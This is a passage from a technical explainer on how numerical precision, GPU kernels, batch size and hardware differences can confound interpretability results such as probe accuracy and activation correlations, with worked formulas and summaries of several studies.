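# How hardware and numerical precision can confound comparisons of interpretability results

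## Why the same model gives different numbers on different hardware

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. With language models, researchers usually take numbers from the middle of the computation and look for patterns, such as whether the numbers separate true sentences from false ones or whether some quantity rises as the prompts get harder. Computers calculate these numbers with limited precision, and two computers running the same model on the same text often produce slightly different results. The differences are usually tiny, but they become a problem when a study compares results from different machines, because some of what appears to be a property of the model may come from the hardware.

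### What an interpretability study measures

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In a model with eight billion weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), an activation typically holds about 4,000 numbers and the stack has 30-odd layers, so a 100-token prompt produces more than ten million numbers.

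Researchers choose a few layers and tokens at which to record a model's activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) saved activations from three models after the third layer and at half, three quarters and the full depth of the model. At each of these layers, Khatri saved them for the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens. Khatri then gave the activations to a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect a property from an activation. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products. This sum is the probe score, and the probe classifies the input by whether the score is above or below a threshold. In one of Khatri's two tasks, the classes were spam and not spam.

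In another common measurement, the researcher saves an activation while running the model on one prompt, then substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the model processes a second prompt. If this changes the probability of the next word a lot, the replaced activation carried information that the model uses. Studies usually correlate the size of this change with something else or compare it between two models.

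Differences between runs can have different causes at prompt tokens and at generated tokens. At a prompt token, every run reads identical text, so a difference between two runs can only come from the arithmetic. At a generated token, a rounding difference may have changed an earlier choice between two almost equally likely words, after which the two runs read different text. Khatri calls a numerical disturbance "benign" if it changes activations but no decision, and "behaviourally consequential" if it changes a discrete choice and with it the model's later input. Khatri puts validity failures, in which the number format cannot represent the activations at all, in a separate category.

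### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Computers store fractional numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The fraction bits hold the digits and the exponent bits hold the scale. Precision, in this literature, means the choice of format, and three formats account for most work on language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours from 256 to 512 |
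|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 0.00003 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.25 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 |

fp16 and bf16 take the same amount of memory and spend it differently. bf16 keeps the range of fp32 and gives up digits, while fp16 keeps three more fraction bits but overflows above 65,504, which is what happened to one of Khatri's three models.

The last column is the one to keep in mind. In bf16 there is no 257. A computer that has to store 257 rounds it to the nearest number available, and since 256 and 258 are equally near, a tie-breaking rule applies: take the neighbour whose last bit is zero. That is 256. So the result of adding 1 twice to 256 depends on where the brackets go:

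$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 1 \;\rightarrow\; 256$$

$$256 + (1 + 1) \;\rightarrow\; 256 + 2 \;\rightarrow\; 258$$

The two orders give different answers even though each addition is rounded correctly. Using more digits makes the differences smaller but doesn't eliminate them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, demonstrates this with eight numbers that should sum to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders in Python, using 64-bit numbers, gave 102 different answers, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

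The bf16 example exaggerates what happens in practice. A kernel, the small program that performs one operation such as a matrix product on the chip, usually keeps its running total in fp32 even when its inputs are bf16, and rounds to bf16 once at the end. In fp32 both orders above give 258. But fp32 totals also round in their last digits, and a matrix product inside a language model adds thousands of terms. The final rounding to bf16 usually removes the resulting small differences, but occasionally it magnifies one. If one order of addition gives 256.9999 and another gives 257.0001, the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 2. Two kernels with identical inputs should therefore agree to the last bit on most outputs and differ by a whole bf16 step on a few. Those differences pass into the next layer's input, and from there into later layers.

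The running total does not always stay in fp32 either. Most of this research runs in PyTorch, a software library. According to its documentation, *Numerical accuracy* (2026), some GPUs convert intermediate totals to the smaller format for speed, and the setting that permits this is on by default for bf16.

The order of addition stops affecting a sum only when no step needs rounding. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) bases a training method on this fact, using a 4-bit number format. The numbers are so short that an fp32 total could hold every partial sum exactly, in any order, for 99.2% of the matrix-product outputs tested. Sums that are exact in every order should be much rarer with bf16, because bf16 numbers have more bits and each has its own exponent.

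### How the hardware changes the sum

The backend is the software layer that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. NVIDIA GPUs use CUDA, Apple GPUs use MPS, and ordinary CPUs use various libraries. Each backend has its own kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic, so moving a model from a laptop to a rented GPU replaces almost all of them, even though the researcher changes only one line of code.

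Even within one brand of chip, kernels divide the work differently. Take a matrix product whose result has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, where each entry is one long sum. A standard kernel cuts the result into 64 square tiles, 128 entries on a side, and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's processing cores, which does all the additions for that tile. An A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 108 active cores, and the H100 that followed it has 132, so many cores would be idle. A kernel can instead split each sum into parts, have different cores add up the parts, and then combine the subtotals. This is faster, but it changes how the additions are grouped, which can change the rounded result. Whether a split saves time depends partly on how many cores are free, so a chip with a different number of cores may well get a different split. Rhyner and colleagues note that software frameworks choose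 kernels based on the shape of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes timing tests.

Matrix products run on special circuits called tensor cores. The order in which a tensor core adds is wired into the chip, below the level of the kernels, so no software setting can change it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) models this hardware behavior in detail for several NVIDIA GPUs. On the A100, the bf16 circuit adds eight products to the running total in one step, after aligning them with the largest and cutting off the low-order bits that no longer fit. Other chip generations are wired differently.

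Operations other than addition can also give different results on different hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs compute exponentials, reciprocals and square roots from lookup tables specific to the architecture, and Cankaya found results that differed from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last binary digit. Language models use exponentials in every attention layer to calculate how much weight each earlier token should get. Many models also use sines and cosines to mark each token's position, and GPUs and CPUs compute these with different math libraries, which don't always give the same results.

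Results differ even more between chips from different manufacturers. Rhyner and colleagues point out that AMD and NVIDIA hardware would not produce identical bits even if both were forced to add numbers in the same order, because the two round intermediate values differently. PyTorch also does not guarantee bitwise identical results across platforms or across its own releases.

### When fp32 is not quite fp32

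Two runs can also use different precision even when the program reports fp32 for both. NVIDIA's GPUs since the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, have a fast mode called TensorFloat-32, or TF32. The input and output matrices are fp32, but the tensor cores use only the first 10 fraction bits of each input during multiplication, as many as fp16 has. As a result, according to PyTorch, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix (the matrix counterpart of multiplying by 1) can return a different matrix.

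As of June 2026, PyTorch by default leaves TF32 off for matrix products and on for convolutions, an operation common in image models. A transformer, the standard design for a language model, consists almost entirely of matrix products, so a run with default settings now uses full fp32 for nearly all of its computation. An older edition of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* shows that in version 1.11, users had to turn TF32 off if they wanted full accuracy. From version 1.12, PyTorch left it off for matrix products unless the user turned it on. An fp32 result from an old installation on an A100 may therefore rest on 10-bit products, while the same script on an older card without TF32 would have used all 23 bits. Scripts can still turn TF32 on, and PyTorch recommends doing so for networks that don't need the extra accuracy. Readers therefore can't tell whether a run used TF32 if the methods section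 gives the precision only as "fp32".

TF32 also provides an unusually clear example of a hardware difference that biases results in one direction. In this mode, AMD's MI300 GPUs round down as they accumulate, while NVIDIA's round to the nearest value. According to PyTorch, this gives the AMD chip a small negative bias that NVIDIA's lacks. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel errors that scatter evenly around zero, but it may not cancel a bias like this one.

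### Batch size and the Thinking Machines Lab post

GPUs work most efficiently when they process many inputs together, in a batch. Mathematically, the result for one input doesn't depend on the others in its batch, but in practice they can affect the numbers the GPU computes for it. Researchers took some time to recognize how much of the variation in a model's results this explains.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. On commercial services it often does not. The popular explanation was that many GPU cores add to the same total in whatever order they finish, so the order of addition varies at random. Programmers call this kind of addition an atomic add.

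Thinking Machines Lab argued that the race explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because the kernels used to process a prompt and generate an answer rarely use atomic adds. In its test, multiplying the same two bf16 matrices on a GPU a thousand times gave bitwise identical results. Changing the batch size, however, can change the results. In another test, the first row of a matrix product differed by as much as 1,669 when computed alone rather than with 2,047 other rows, in an example whose individual products were as large as a million.

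Batch size affects the output because it determines whether the kernel splits sums as described above. A large batch keeps every core busy, so each sum can stay on one core. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits the sums across them. A server batches whatever requests arrive together, so the batch size depends on traffic that no single user can predict. According to the post, this is the main cause of varying output at temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the group behind a widely used inference program, adopts the same explanation.

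The remedy is batch invariance, which means that an input's result does not depend on how many other inputs are processed with it. A kernel achieves this by adding up each result in the same order at every batch size. Three operations in a transformer involve long sums and need this change. In normalization, which rescales each activation, one core computes the whole sum for a given token, even though this leaves cores idle when batches are small. For matrix products, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for all shapes, which reduced speed by about 20%. Attention is harder because it sums over all earlier tokens, and the sum has to be split for long texts. Fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number keeps the order the same, so a sum over 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

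Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The standard kernels produced 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. The inference program SGLang has since adopted such kernels, and vLLM's *batch invariant* documents a module for them in vLLM, another inference program.

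An interpretability researcher with a private GPU has no traffic from other users, but batch size can still vary because people tend to choose it by how much fits in memory, and memory differs from chip to chip. Someone who runs 16 prompts at a time on a large card and 4 at a time on a small one has changed the order of addition in two ways, through the chip and through the batch size. Short prompts seem to be more affected by batch size. Cankaya found that when a model was reading prompts, the effect of batch size disappeared above about 4,000 tokens, where the choice of kernel stopped changing. In those experiments, the number of other texts in the batch sometimes affected the results, but their content never did.

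### Repeats, setups and faults

People use the word "nondeterminism" for several problems that call for different responses. The execution environment is the full hardware and software setup used to run the model, including the chip, its driver, the backend and library versions, the number format, the batch size and the kernel settings.

Variation between repeats, where the same execution environment gives different numbers on different runs, is less common than people often assume. Cankaya got bit-identical results every time after fixing the GPU model, software versions, kernels and batch size, even across two A100 cards from different cloud companies. The exception was a kernel for certain compressed models, which used atomic adds and varied from run to run. Running the measurement twice reveals this kind of variation, and averaging over repeats reduces it.

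Some differences between setups are repeatable, meaning that each execution environment gives the same answer every time but the answers differ between environments. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on a CPU and predicts the GPU's results. For attention at 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million intermediate values to the last bit, so those values were not random. Repeating the measurement and averaging the results can't reveal or reduce such a difference, because every repeat contains the same discrepancy. Software versions can also cause differences. On the same type of GPU, activations from CUDA 11.8 and CUDA 12.1 differed by 1–5%, whereas versions 12.8 and 12.9 agreed exactly. In Cankaya's rough ranking, the number format matters most, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU model, with batch size further down.

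Batch-invariant kernels do not remove these differences. Thinking Machines Lab states that a repeatable result on one machine is not "hardware/software version invariant". Rhyner and colleagues, however, got bit-identical results on an AMD and an NVIDIA chip through 200 steps of training an 8-billion-weight model. Their method works only for the 4-bit format and made each training step 12–60% slower in the larger tests.

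A backend can also be faulty and return an answer that no legitimate order of addition would produce. An error like this is silent if no crash or warning comes with it. It can look like a repeatable difference between setups, because the same wrong number can appear every time on one device and not on the other. Engineers face this problem whenever they test a new kernel. Correct kernels disagree slightly, so a test has to allow some tolerance, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that incorrect kernels can pass the test because of it.

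### What makes a difference a confound

Differences in execution environment do not necessarily spoil a comparison. A device confound arises when the execution environment varies together with the condition under study, so that researchers cannot tell from the data which of the two produced the effect.

Khatri's own experiment confounds number format with hardware for two of its models. It tested how activations change when the format changes from fp32 to bf16. Most runs used an NVIDIA L4, but eight billion weights at four bytes each take up 32 gigabytes, more than an L4 can hold, so the fp32 runs of the two larger models used an A100. For those models, every fp32 activation came from one chip and every bf16 activation from another. Any difference between the two sets could come from the format, the chip, or both, and collecting more data in the same way would not show which. Khatri labelled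 the affected comparisons and based claims about precision alone on the smallest model, which ran on the L4 in every format.

The comparison is confounded because each format ran on a different chip. If each format had run equally often on both chips, the hardware would have added some scatter to the results without favouring either format. This pairing tends to arise for practical reasons, for example because the big model needs the big card, or because the follow-up experiment happens a year later on whatever hardware the cloud provider then offers.

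Detecting a hardware difference later requires a record of the hardware used for each run, and these records often lack detail. In *ORBIT-FMIB*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues (2026) repeated their own analysis of a protein model on an H100. They could not confirm that the first run used the same hardware, because its log listed the device only as "cuda".

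## How a change of device can move a correlation

Whether an incomplete hardware record matters depends on what the study reports. Many interpretability studies report a correlation, such as one between probe score and prompt difficulty. Some hardware differences cannot change a correlation, but others can create one between unrelated variables.

Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r, measures how closely two variables x and y follow a straight line. For each item, take the distance of x from its average and the distance of y from its average, and multiply them. The average of these products is the covariance. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, which measure how widely x and y spread around their averages, gives a number between −1 and 1:

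$$r = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, y)}{s_x s_y}$$

This formula uses only distances from the average, so adding a constant to every x leaves r unchanged. Multiplying every x by a positive constant also leaves r unchanged, because the covariance and the standard deviation of x change by the same factor. If a second GPU raised every probe score by 5, or made every score 3% larger, the correlation between score and difficulty would be the same on both GPUs. But these changes can affect results that depend on a fixed threshold. A probe that flags every input scoring above 2 would flag many more inputs if every score rose by 5.

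Switching devices can still change r if the study mixes runs from two devices, if rounding shifts each item by a different amount, or if the model writes different text on the new device.

### Pooling runs from two devices

Suppose a researcher runs half the prompts on a laptop and half on a rented GPU, then computes one correlation, r, between x and y over all of them. The four laptop prompts give (x, y) values of (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3). These points form a square, so r is 0. The GPU's values are higher by 2 on both variables, which gives (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (5, 5), and r is again 0. But the eight points together trend upward, and their r is 0.50.

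To get the general formula, let ρ be the correlation within each device, and let s_x and s_y be the standard deviations within each device. The second device handles a share p of the items and adds a to every x and b to every y. A quantity that equals a for a share p of the items and 0 for the rest has a variance of a²p(1−p). The offsets add this amount to the variance of x, the matching amount to the variance of y, and abp(1−p) to the covariance:

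$$r = \frac{\rho s_x s_y + ab\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{\left(s_x^2 + a^2 p(1-p)\right)\left(s_y^2 + b^2 p(1-p)\right)}}$$

The table gives some results for an even split between the devices, with offsets in units of the spread within one device.

| r within each device | Offset in x | Offset in y | r after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000025 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.42 |
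| −0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0.35 |

An offset in just one variable weakens a correlation but cannot create one. Offsets in both variables can create a correlation or, if large enough, reverse the sign of an existing one, as in the last row.

The offset in y can also come from how prompts are assigned to devices. A prompt's difficulty doesn't depend on the chip, but if a researcher sends the long, hard prompts to the card with more memory, the prompts on the two devices will differ in average difficulty. If that card also shifts the probe scores, difficulty and score will correlate in the pooled data even if the model's activations are unrelated to difficulty.

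Ordinary rounding is unlikely to produce offsets close to the size of the spread. Khatri compared activations at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. If larger batches pushed the activations steadily in one direction, the distance between the results for 4 and 16 would equal the distance from 4 to 8 plus the distance from 8 to 16. In the 16-bit formats, all three distances were about equal, as expected if each batch size produced unrelated rounding errors. A large constant offset would more plausibly come from a faulty kernel, or from a library update that changed how the software prepares the prompt.

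Centring both variables by device, which means subtracting each device's average from the values it produced, removes constant offsets. In the example above, this puts the corners of both squares at plus and minus 1, so the pooled r is 0. In the formula, a and b become 0, so r equals ρ. If one device also stretches the values, the researcher can then divide the centred values by each device's standard deviation.

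Centring works only if the two devices handled comparable prompts. If the laptop ran all the easy prompts and the GPU all the hard ones, the gap between their averages reflects both hardware and difficulty. Subtracting the averages then removes the real effect of difficulty along with the false effect of the hardware.

### Rounding noise

Rounding usually shifts each item by a different amount, which makes it resemble the measurement error of a laboratory instrument. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, worked out what such errors do to correlations between, for example, the concentrations of two substances in blood. In their simplest model, each measured value is the true value plus a random error that has nothing to do with the true value or with the error in the other variable. The psychologist Charles Spearman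 showed in 1904 that errors of this kind pull r towards zero. If the errors have standard deviations t_x and t_y, then

$$r = \rho \sqrt{\frac{s_x^2}{s_x^2 + t_x^2} \cdot \frac{s_y^2}{s_y^2 + t_y^2}}$$

Each fraction is the reliability of one variable, the share of its measured variance that reflects real differences between items. If the true correlation is 0.6 and only one variable is noisy, noise of 1% of the spread lowers the measured correlation to 0.59997, which no study would distinguish from 0.6. Noise of 10% lowers it to 0.597, noise of 50% to 0.54, and noise as large as the spread to 0.42.

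Collecting more items does not help, because the error changes the value that r converges to. The error can also matter when a study sorts pairs into correlated and uncorrelated. Saccenti and colleagues simulated three substances and linked any two whose correlation exceeded 0.6, a common cutoff in their field. An error variance of about 15% of the real variance pushed one truly correlated pair below the cutoff. A researcher who uses a fixed cutoff to draw a network of related features inside a language model could lose links in the same way.

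Averaging over repeated runs doesn't reduce rounding errors that are the same on every run. Changing the batch size produces new errors, at least where it changes the order in which the kernel adds numbers, so rerunning the same items at two or three batch sizes gives a rough idea of how large t is.

Unequal noise can also look like a difference between models. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6 in two models, and a researcher runs one in fp32 and the other in bf16. If bf16 rounding adds noise to one variable with a standard deviation half that of the variable's true values, the researcher will report 0.60 for the first model and 0.54 for the second.

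### When one percent is a lot

In bf16, changing the batch size moved the activations in Khatri's experiment by a median of about 1% in the two larger models and 0.5% in the smallest. These percentages are relative to the length of the activation vector, but the formula above uses the noise relative to the spread across items. Putting 1% into the formula therefore wouldn't show that rounding never matters.

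The two can differ enormously. Suppose that one number in an activation averages 100 and varies by about 1 from prompt to prompt. An error of 1% of its value is also about 1, as large as everything the researcher is trying to measure. When the error in x is proportional to the value, and y has no error, the correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \left(1 + \mu_x^2 / s_x^2\right) m^2}}$$

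where μ_x is the average of x and m is the typical error as a fraction of the value. The general version of this formula had a mistake in the original paper, which Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2023), in *Author Correction*, put right. With a true r of 0.6 and an error of 1%, an average of zero leaves r at 0.6. An average ten times the spread gives 0.597, and an average a hundred times the spread gives 0.42.

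Subtraction causes the same trouble, because it cancels what two numbers have in common but leaves their rounding errors. A researcher who swaps an activation from one prompt into another often measures the effect as the difference between two large, nearly equal numbers. For example, 300 and 302 are adjacent values in bf16, and moving each by one step can turn their difference of 2 into anything from −2 to 6.

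A probe score adds up thousands of numbers, and many of their errors cancel. If an error with 1% of the activation vector's length pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about one sixty-fourth of it would typically fall along the direction the probe reads. But Khatri found that the actual errors tend to be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so a researcher can't assume that they will barely affect the quantity under study.

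Changing the batch size or number format made almost no difference to Khatri's probes at the last prompt token. The probabilities that a probe assigned in two such runs correlated at 1.000. When two measurements of the same items are equally noisy, the correlation between them equals their reliability, so rounding would have no visible effect on how these probabilities correlate with anything else. A single large activation, or a small difference between two such activations, may be less reliable.

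### Noise that two variables share

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in x and y are unrelated, but in interpretability research both variables often come from the same forward pass. If rounding in an early layer makes an activation slightly too large, the vector's length at layer 10 and a probe score at layer 20 may both be too high. Such shared errors look like a correlation between the two quantities.

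Saccenti and colleagues model this with an error that takes the same value in both variables. If its standard deviation is c and there is no other noise, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\rho s_x s_y + c^2}{\sqrt{\left(s_x^2 + c^2\right)\left(s_y^2 + c^2\right)}}$$

When two unrelated variables each have a standard deviation of 1, an error shared by both produces a correlation of 0.50 if its standard deviation is 1, 0.20 if it is 0.5, and 0.0001 if it is 0.01. Shared rounding noise, too, therefore has to be a sizeable fraction of the variables' spread before it noticeably changes the correlation.

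Shared errors can also make a correlation too low. In chemical analysis, software sometimes splits one combined signal into two peaks, and if it makes one peak too large, it makes the other too small by the same amount. Similarly, the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible next words sum to 1, so an error that raises one must lower others, which pushes the correlation between them downward.

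Many studies also use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of variables varies most. In a simulation by Saccenti and colleagues, only some of the variables contributed to the main pattern in the clean data. After the researchers added error, some of it shared by all the variables, every variable contributed about equally. An interpretability researcher might read such a result as evidence of a general factor inside the model.

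### Changed text

Rounding has a larger effect when it changes the text itself. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two bf16 runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differ from that word on.

Suppose that a study correlates some activation metric at a generated token with a fixed property of the prompt, such as a difficulty rating. On a second device, a share q of the items gets new text. If the metric has the same average and spread on the new texts as on the old ones, the correlation is approximately

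$$r \approx (1 - q)\rho + q\rho'$$

where ρ is the correlation for the items whose text stayed the same and ρ′ the correlation for the items with new text. With q = 0.25, roughly what Khatri found at the 20th generated token after a batch-size change in bf16, a ρ of 0.6 and a ρ′ of 0 give an r of 0.45.

A ρ′ of 0 is a pessimistic assumption, because the new text answers the same prompt, comes from the same model and usually shares its opening words with the old text. If hard prompts raise the metric, they will probably raise it for the new wording too. With a ρ′ of 0.5, r would be 0.575.

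Across Khatri's pairs of runs, about a fifth of the texts had diverged at one of the recorded tokens, yet the probe's probabilities at the 20th token still correlated at 0.961. If the probabilities had agreed perfectly on the unchanged texts and been unrelated on the changed ones, the correlation would have been about 0.79. The observed 0.961 therefore implies a correlation of roughly 0.8 on the changed texts. Khatri's probes classified the sentiment of film reviews and recognized spam, properties that depend mainly on the prompt. A metric that depends more on exact wording could correlate less well between runs.

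The assumption of equal averages and spreads can fail too, most obviously because the new text may be much longer or shorter. Yuan and colleagues ran each test question in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes, and always took the most probable token. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the answer's length across the setups. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, this averaged 9,190 tokens in bf16 and 0 in fp32 on a set of competition mathematics problems. For an ordinary 8-billion-weight chat model on another set of mathematics problems, it averaged 124 tokens in bf16 and 3 in fp32. These results do not isolate the effect of GPU type, because the number of GPUs and the batch size also varied across the setups.

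Length variation as large as the reasoning model's would weaken any correlation between answer length and another measure. If the typical lengths for different problems also had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, the noise would be as large as the spread, and a true correlation of 0.6 would come out near 0.42. A setup that made answers consistently longer would instead add an offset to every measure that grows with length, and pooling its runs with those from other setups would create correlations among those measures.

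### A study that counts words and records activations together

A study of how language models describe themselves shows how text length can affect both variables in a correlation. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) asked models to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "What are you?" Dadfar counted certain families of words in each output and recorded the activations at one layer for every generated token. Dadfar wanted to know whether the words correspond to anything measurable inside the model while it writes them.

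Dadfar reduced each run's activations to a few numbers. One was autocorrelation, which measures how closely the length of the activation vector at each token follows its length at the token before. Another was low-frequency spectral power, which measures how strongly the vector's length rises and falls in slow waves over the whole text. Across 50 runs of Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, the number of words such as "loop" and "recursive" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.44. Across 50 runs of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B, the number of words such as "expand" and "widen" correlated with spectral power at 0.58, and the number of words such as "mirror" and "reflect" correlated with it at 0.62.

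Word counts and raw spectral power both grow with the length of the text. Length therefore acts like the shared error described above, except that it multiplies both variables instead of adding to them. Suppose the rate at which a model uses a word and the spectral power per token are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation across runs of 30% of its average. If length varies independently of both, with a standard deviation of 50% of its average, the total word count and total power will correlate at 0.69.

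Dadfar checked for this with ten common words. In the Llama runs, the count of "the" correlated with spectral power at 0.65, more than any of the introspective words. Dadfar therefore divided the power by the number of tokens. In the Qwen runs, "expand" then correlated with the adjusted power at 0.59 and "mirror" at 0.60, while all the common words fell below 0.13. The division also eliminated one apparent finding, as the correlation between "resonance" and medium-frequency power dropped from 0.45 to −0.04.

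The correction covers only one of the two variables, because Dadfar left the word counts as raw totals. Dadfar's reason was that a model that examines itself more deeply also writes more, which makes length a result of the process under study. But if power per token depended on length, it could still correlate with raw counts through length. The low correlations for common words are evidence against this, since the number of times a text contains "the" is a fair proxy for its length. Outliers are a separate problem for the "expand" correlation, which falls from 0.58 to 0.38 without them, so a few extreme runs contribute much of it. A change of device that altered only those texts could change r substantially.

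According to *Replication Data* (2026), the data and code from an attempt to repeat the study, the correspondence does not hold after correcting for length or when validated across models. The replicators attribute the activation patterns to long text generation in general. Their finding conflicts with Dadfar's, unless they also corrected the word counts. Either way, the reasons they give are length and the choice of model, neither of which requires a difference in hardware.

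Dadfar ran Llama 70B on rented H100s and a smaller Llama model on an RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. The 70B and Qwen runs used 4-bit quantization, which stores each weight in 4 bits to save memory, and Dadfar did not test whether the correlations hold at full precision. Dadfar also does not say which card ran Qwen or which number format the chips used for arithmetic after unpacking the 4-bit weights. If Qwen ran on a different card, comparing the Llama and Qwen correlations means comparing different hardware as well as different models. Nothing in the paper shows that this affected the results.

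The formulas make some hardware explanations implausible. As a control, Dadfar had Llama write about roller coasters, knitting and other subjects that call for words like "loop". The correlation between these words and autocorrelation fell from 0.44 to 0.05. A constant shift between devices could not have caused the drop, because Dadfar calculated each correlation separately. Rounding noise in one variable could have caused it only if the noise were nearly nine times as large as that variable's real spread.

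Every introspective run in this design started from the same prompt, and the software picked words partly at random, at a temperature of 0.7. Repeating the 50 runs on another card would probably produce 50 new texts, even with the same random seeds. If a researcher paired word counts from the old texts with activations from the new ones, the correlation should be close to zero, because there would be no differences between prompts to link them. If both came from the new texts, a real relationship should still appear, but its measured strength could change considerably. With 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.44 extends from about 0.18 to 0.64, so a repeat that gave 0.30 would not be surprising, even on the original card.

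## The view that the differences are usually harmless

When two machines give slightly different activations for the same text, a researcher can reasonably ignore the difference. Rounding errors are small compared with the differences between inputs, they have no consistent direction, and they seldom change a conclusion because few inputs are close enough to a cutoff for rounding to matter. If this is correct, most interpretability results would come out the same on any working hardware, and researchers should worry more about their prompts and their choice of layer.

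The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Khatri, who tested whether a probe trained on activations from one batch size and number format makes the same predictions on activations from another.

### Why small errors rarely change a verdict

Call the label that a probe assigns to an input the probe's verdict. A rounding error changes the verdict only if it carries the probe score across the threshold, so inputs with scores far from the threshold are safe. If the errors are small, the share of verdicts that change is roughly

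$$\text{share changed} \approx f \times \overline{|\delta|}$$

where the second factor is the average size of the error in the score, and f measures how densely the scores crowd around the threshold. For example, if 2% of the inputs have scores in each one-unit interval near the threshold, f is 0.02, and an average error of 0.05 changes 0.1% of the verdicts.

A more precise number format makes the errors smaller. A good probe makes f smaller, because it separates the scores of the two classes and leaves few inputs in between. The formula also implies that the number of changed verdicts grows in proportion to the noise, so a slightly noisier setup should change only slightly more of them.

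### Probes that read the prompt

Khatri used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4B. The probes had to classify 10,662 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and 5,159 text messages as spam or not spam. Each model processed every text at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in fp32, bf16 and fp16, with the same software, text order and random seed throughout.

For each combination of model, task, format, layer and token position, Khatri trained a linear probe and two small neural-network probes, one with one hidden layer and one with three. Gemma's fp16 runs produced no usable activations, which left 768 probes, all trained on activations at batch size 4. Khatri then tested each probe on the same model's activations at every other combination of batch size and format, and compared the results with the probe's accuracy in the setup it was trained on. This gave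 5,568 comparisons, or transfers, of which 1,392 were for the last prompt token.

The noise in the activations was about as large as expected from the number formats. Changing the batch size moved the activations of the two larger models, Llama and Qwen, by about 1% in bf16. In fp16, it moved them by only 0.17% in Llama and 0.13% in Qwen, just under 8 times less. This matches the three additional fraction bits of fp16, which make each rounding step 2³ = 8 times smaller. In fp32, Llama's and Qwen's activations were almost entirely bit-identical at all three batch sizes, and Gemma's differed by about 5 parts in 10 million.

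The errors grew slowly as they passed through the 30-odd layers, typically by about 1% per layer. The later layers Khatri recorded were only 1.6 times as noisy as the third.

Changing the batch size within bf16 moved Gemma's activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% from switching from fp32 to bf16. The batch-size comparison involves the rounding errors of two bf16 runs, while the precision comparison involves those of only one, because an fp32 run has almost no rounding error. If the two bf16 runs' errors were unrelated, the batch-size difference would be about 1.4 times as large as the precision difference. It was only 1.1 times as large, presumably because the two runs had some of their errors in common.

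These errors had almost no effect on the probes at the prompt. Accuracy did not change in 74% of the transfers, and the largest change was 0.47 percentage points, which is 5 of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. Of the 365 transfers where accuracy changed, it fell in 178 and rose in 187, so the new setup was not systematically worse.

Khatri also ran probes on the activations from both runs of a pair and counted how many verdicts differed. At the prompt, 0.076% of them differed, or about one in 1,300. That average includes fp32 comparisons in which nothing changed. Changing the batch size altered 0.143% of verdicts in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. The ratio is again about 8, as the formula predicts when the noise is 8 times smaller.

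When only the batch size changed and the models ran in fp32, no verdict changed in 201,960 evaluations across the prompt and the generated tokens. For Llama and Qwen, this was almost inevitable at the prompt, because the probes received exactly the same bits each time. The result is still useful to anyone who can run models in fp32.

A test with much larger errors supports the same view. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) studied which methods can detect a language model's false answers, and trained a probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The experiment first used 4-bit weights. To check whether the compression had affected the result, Chauhan ran the same questions and answers through the model in fp16 and trained the probe again.

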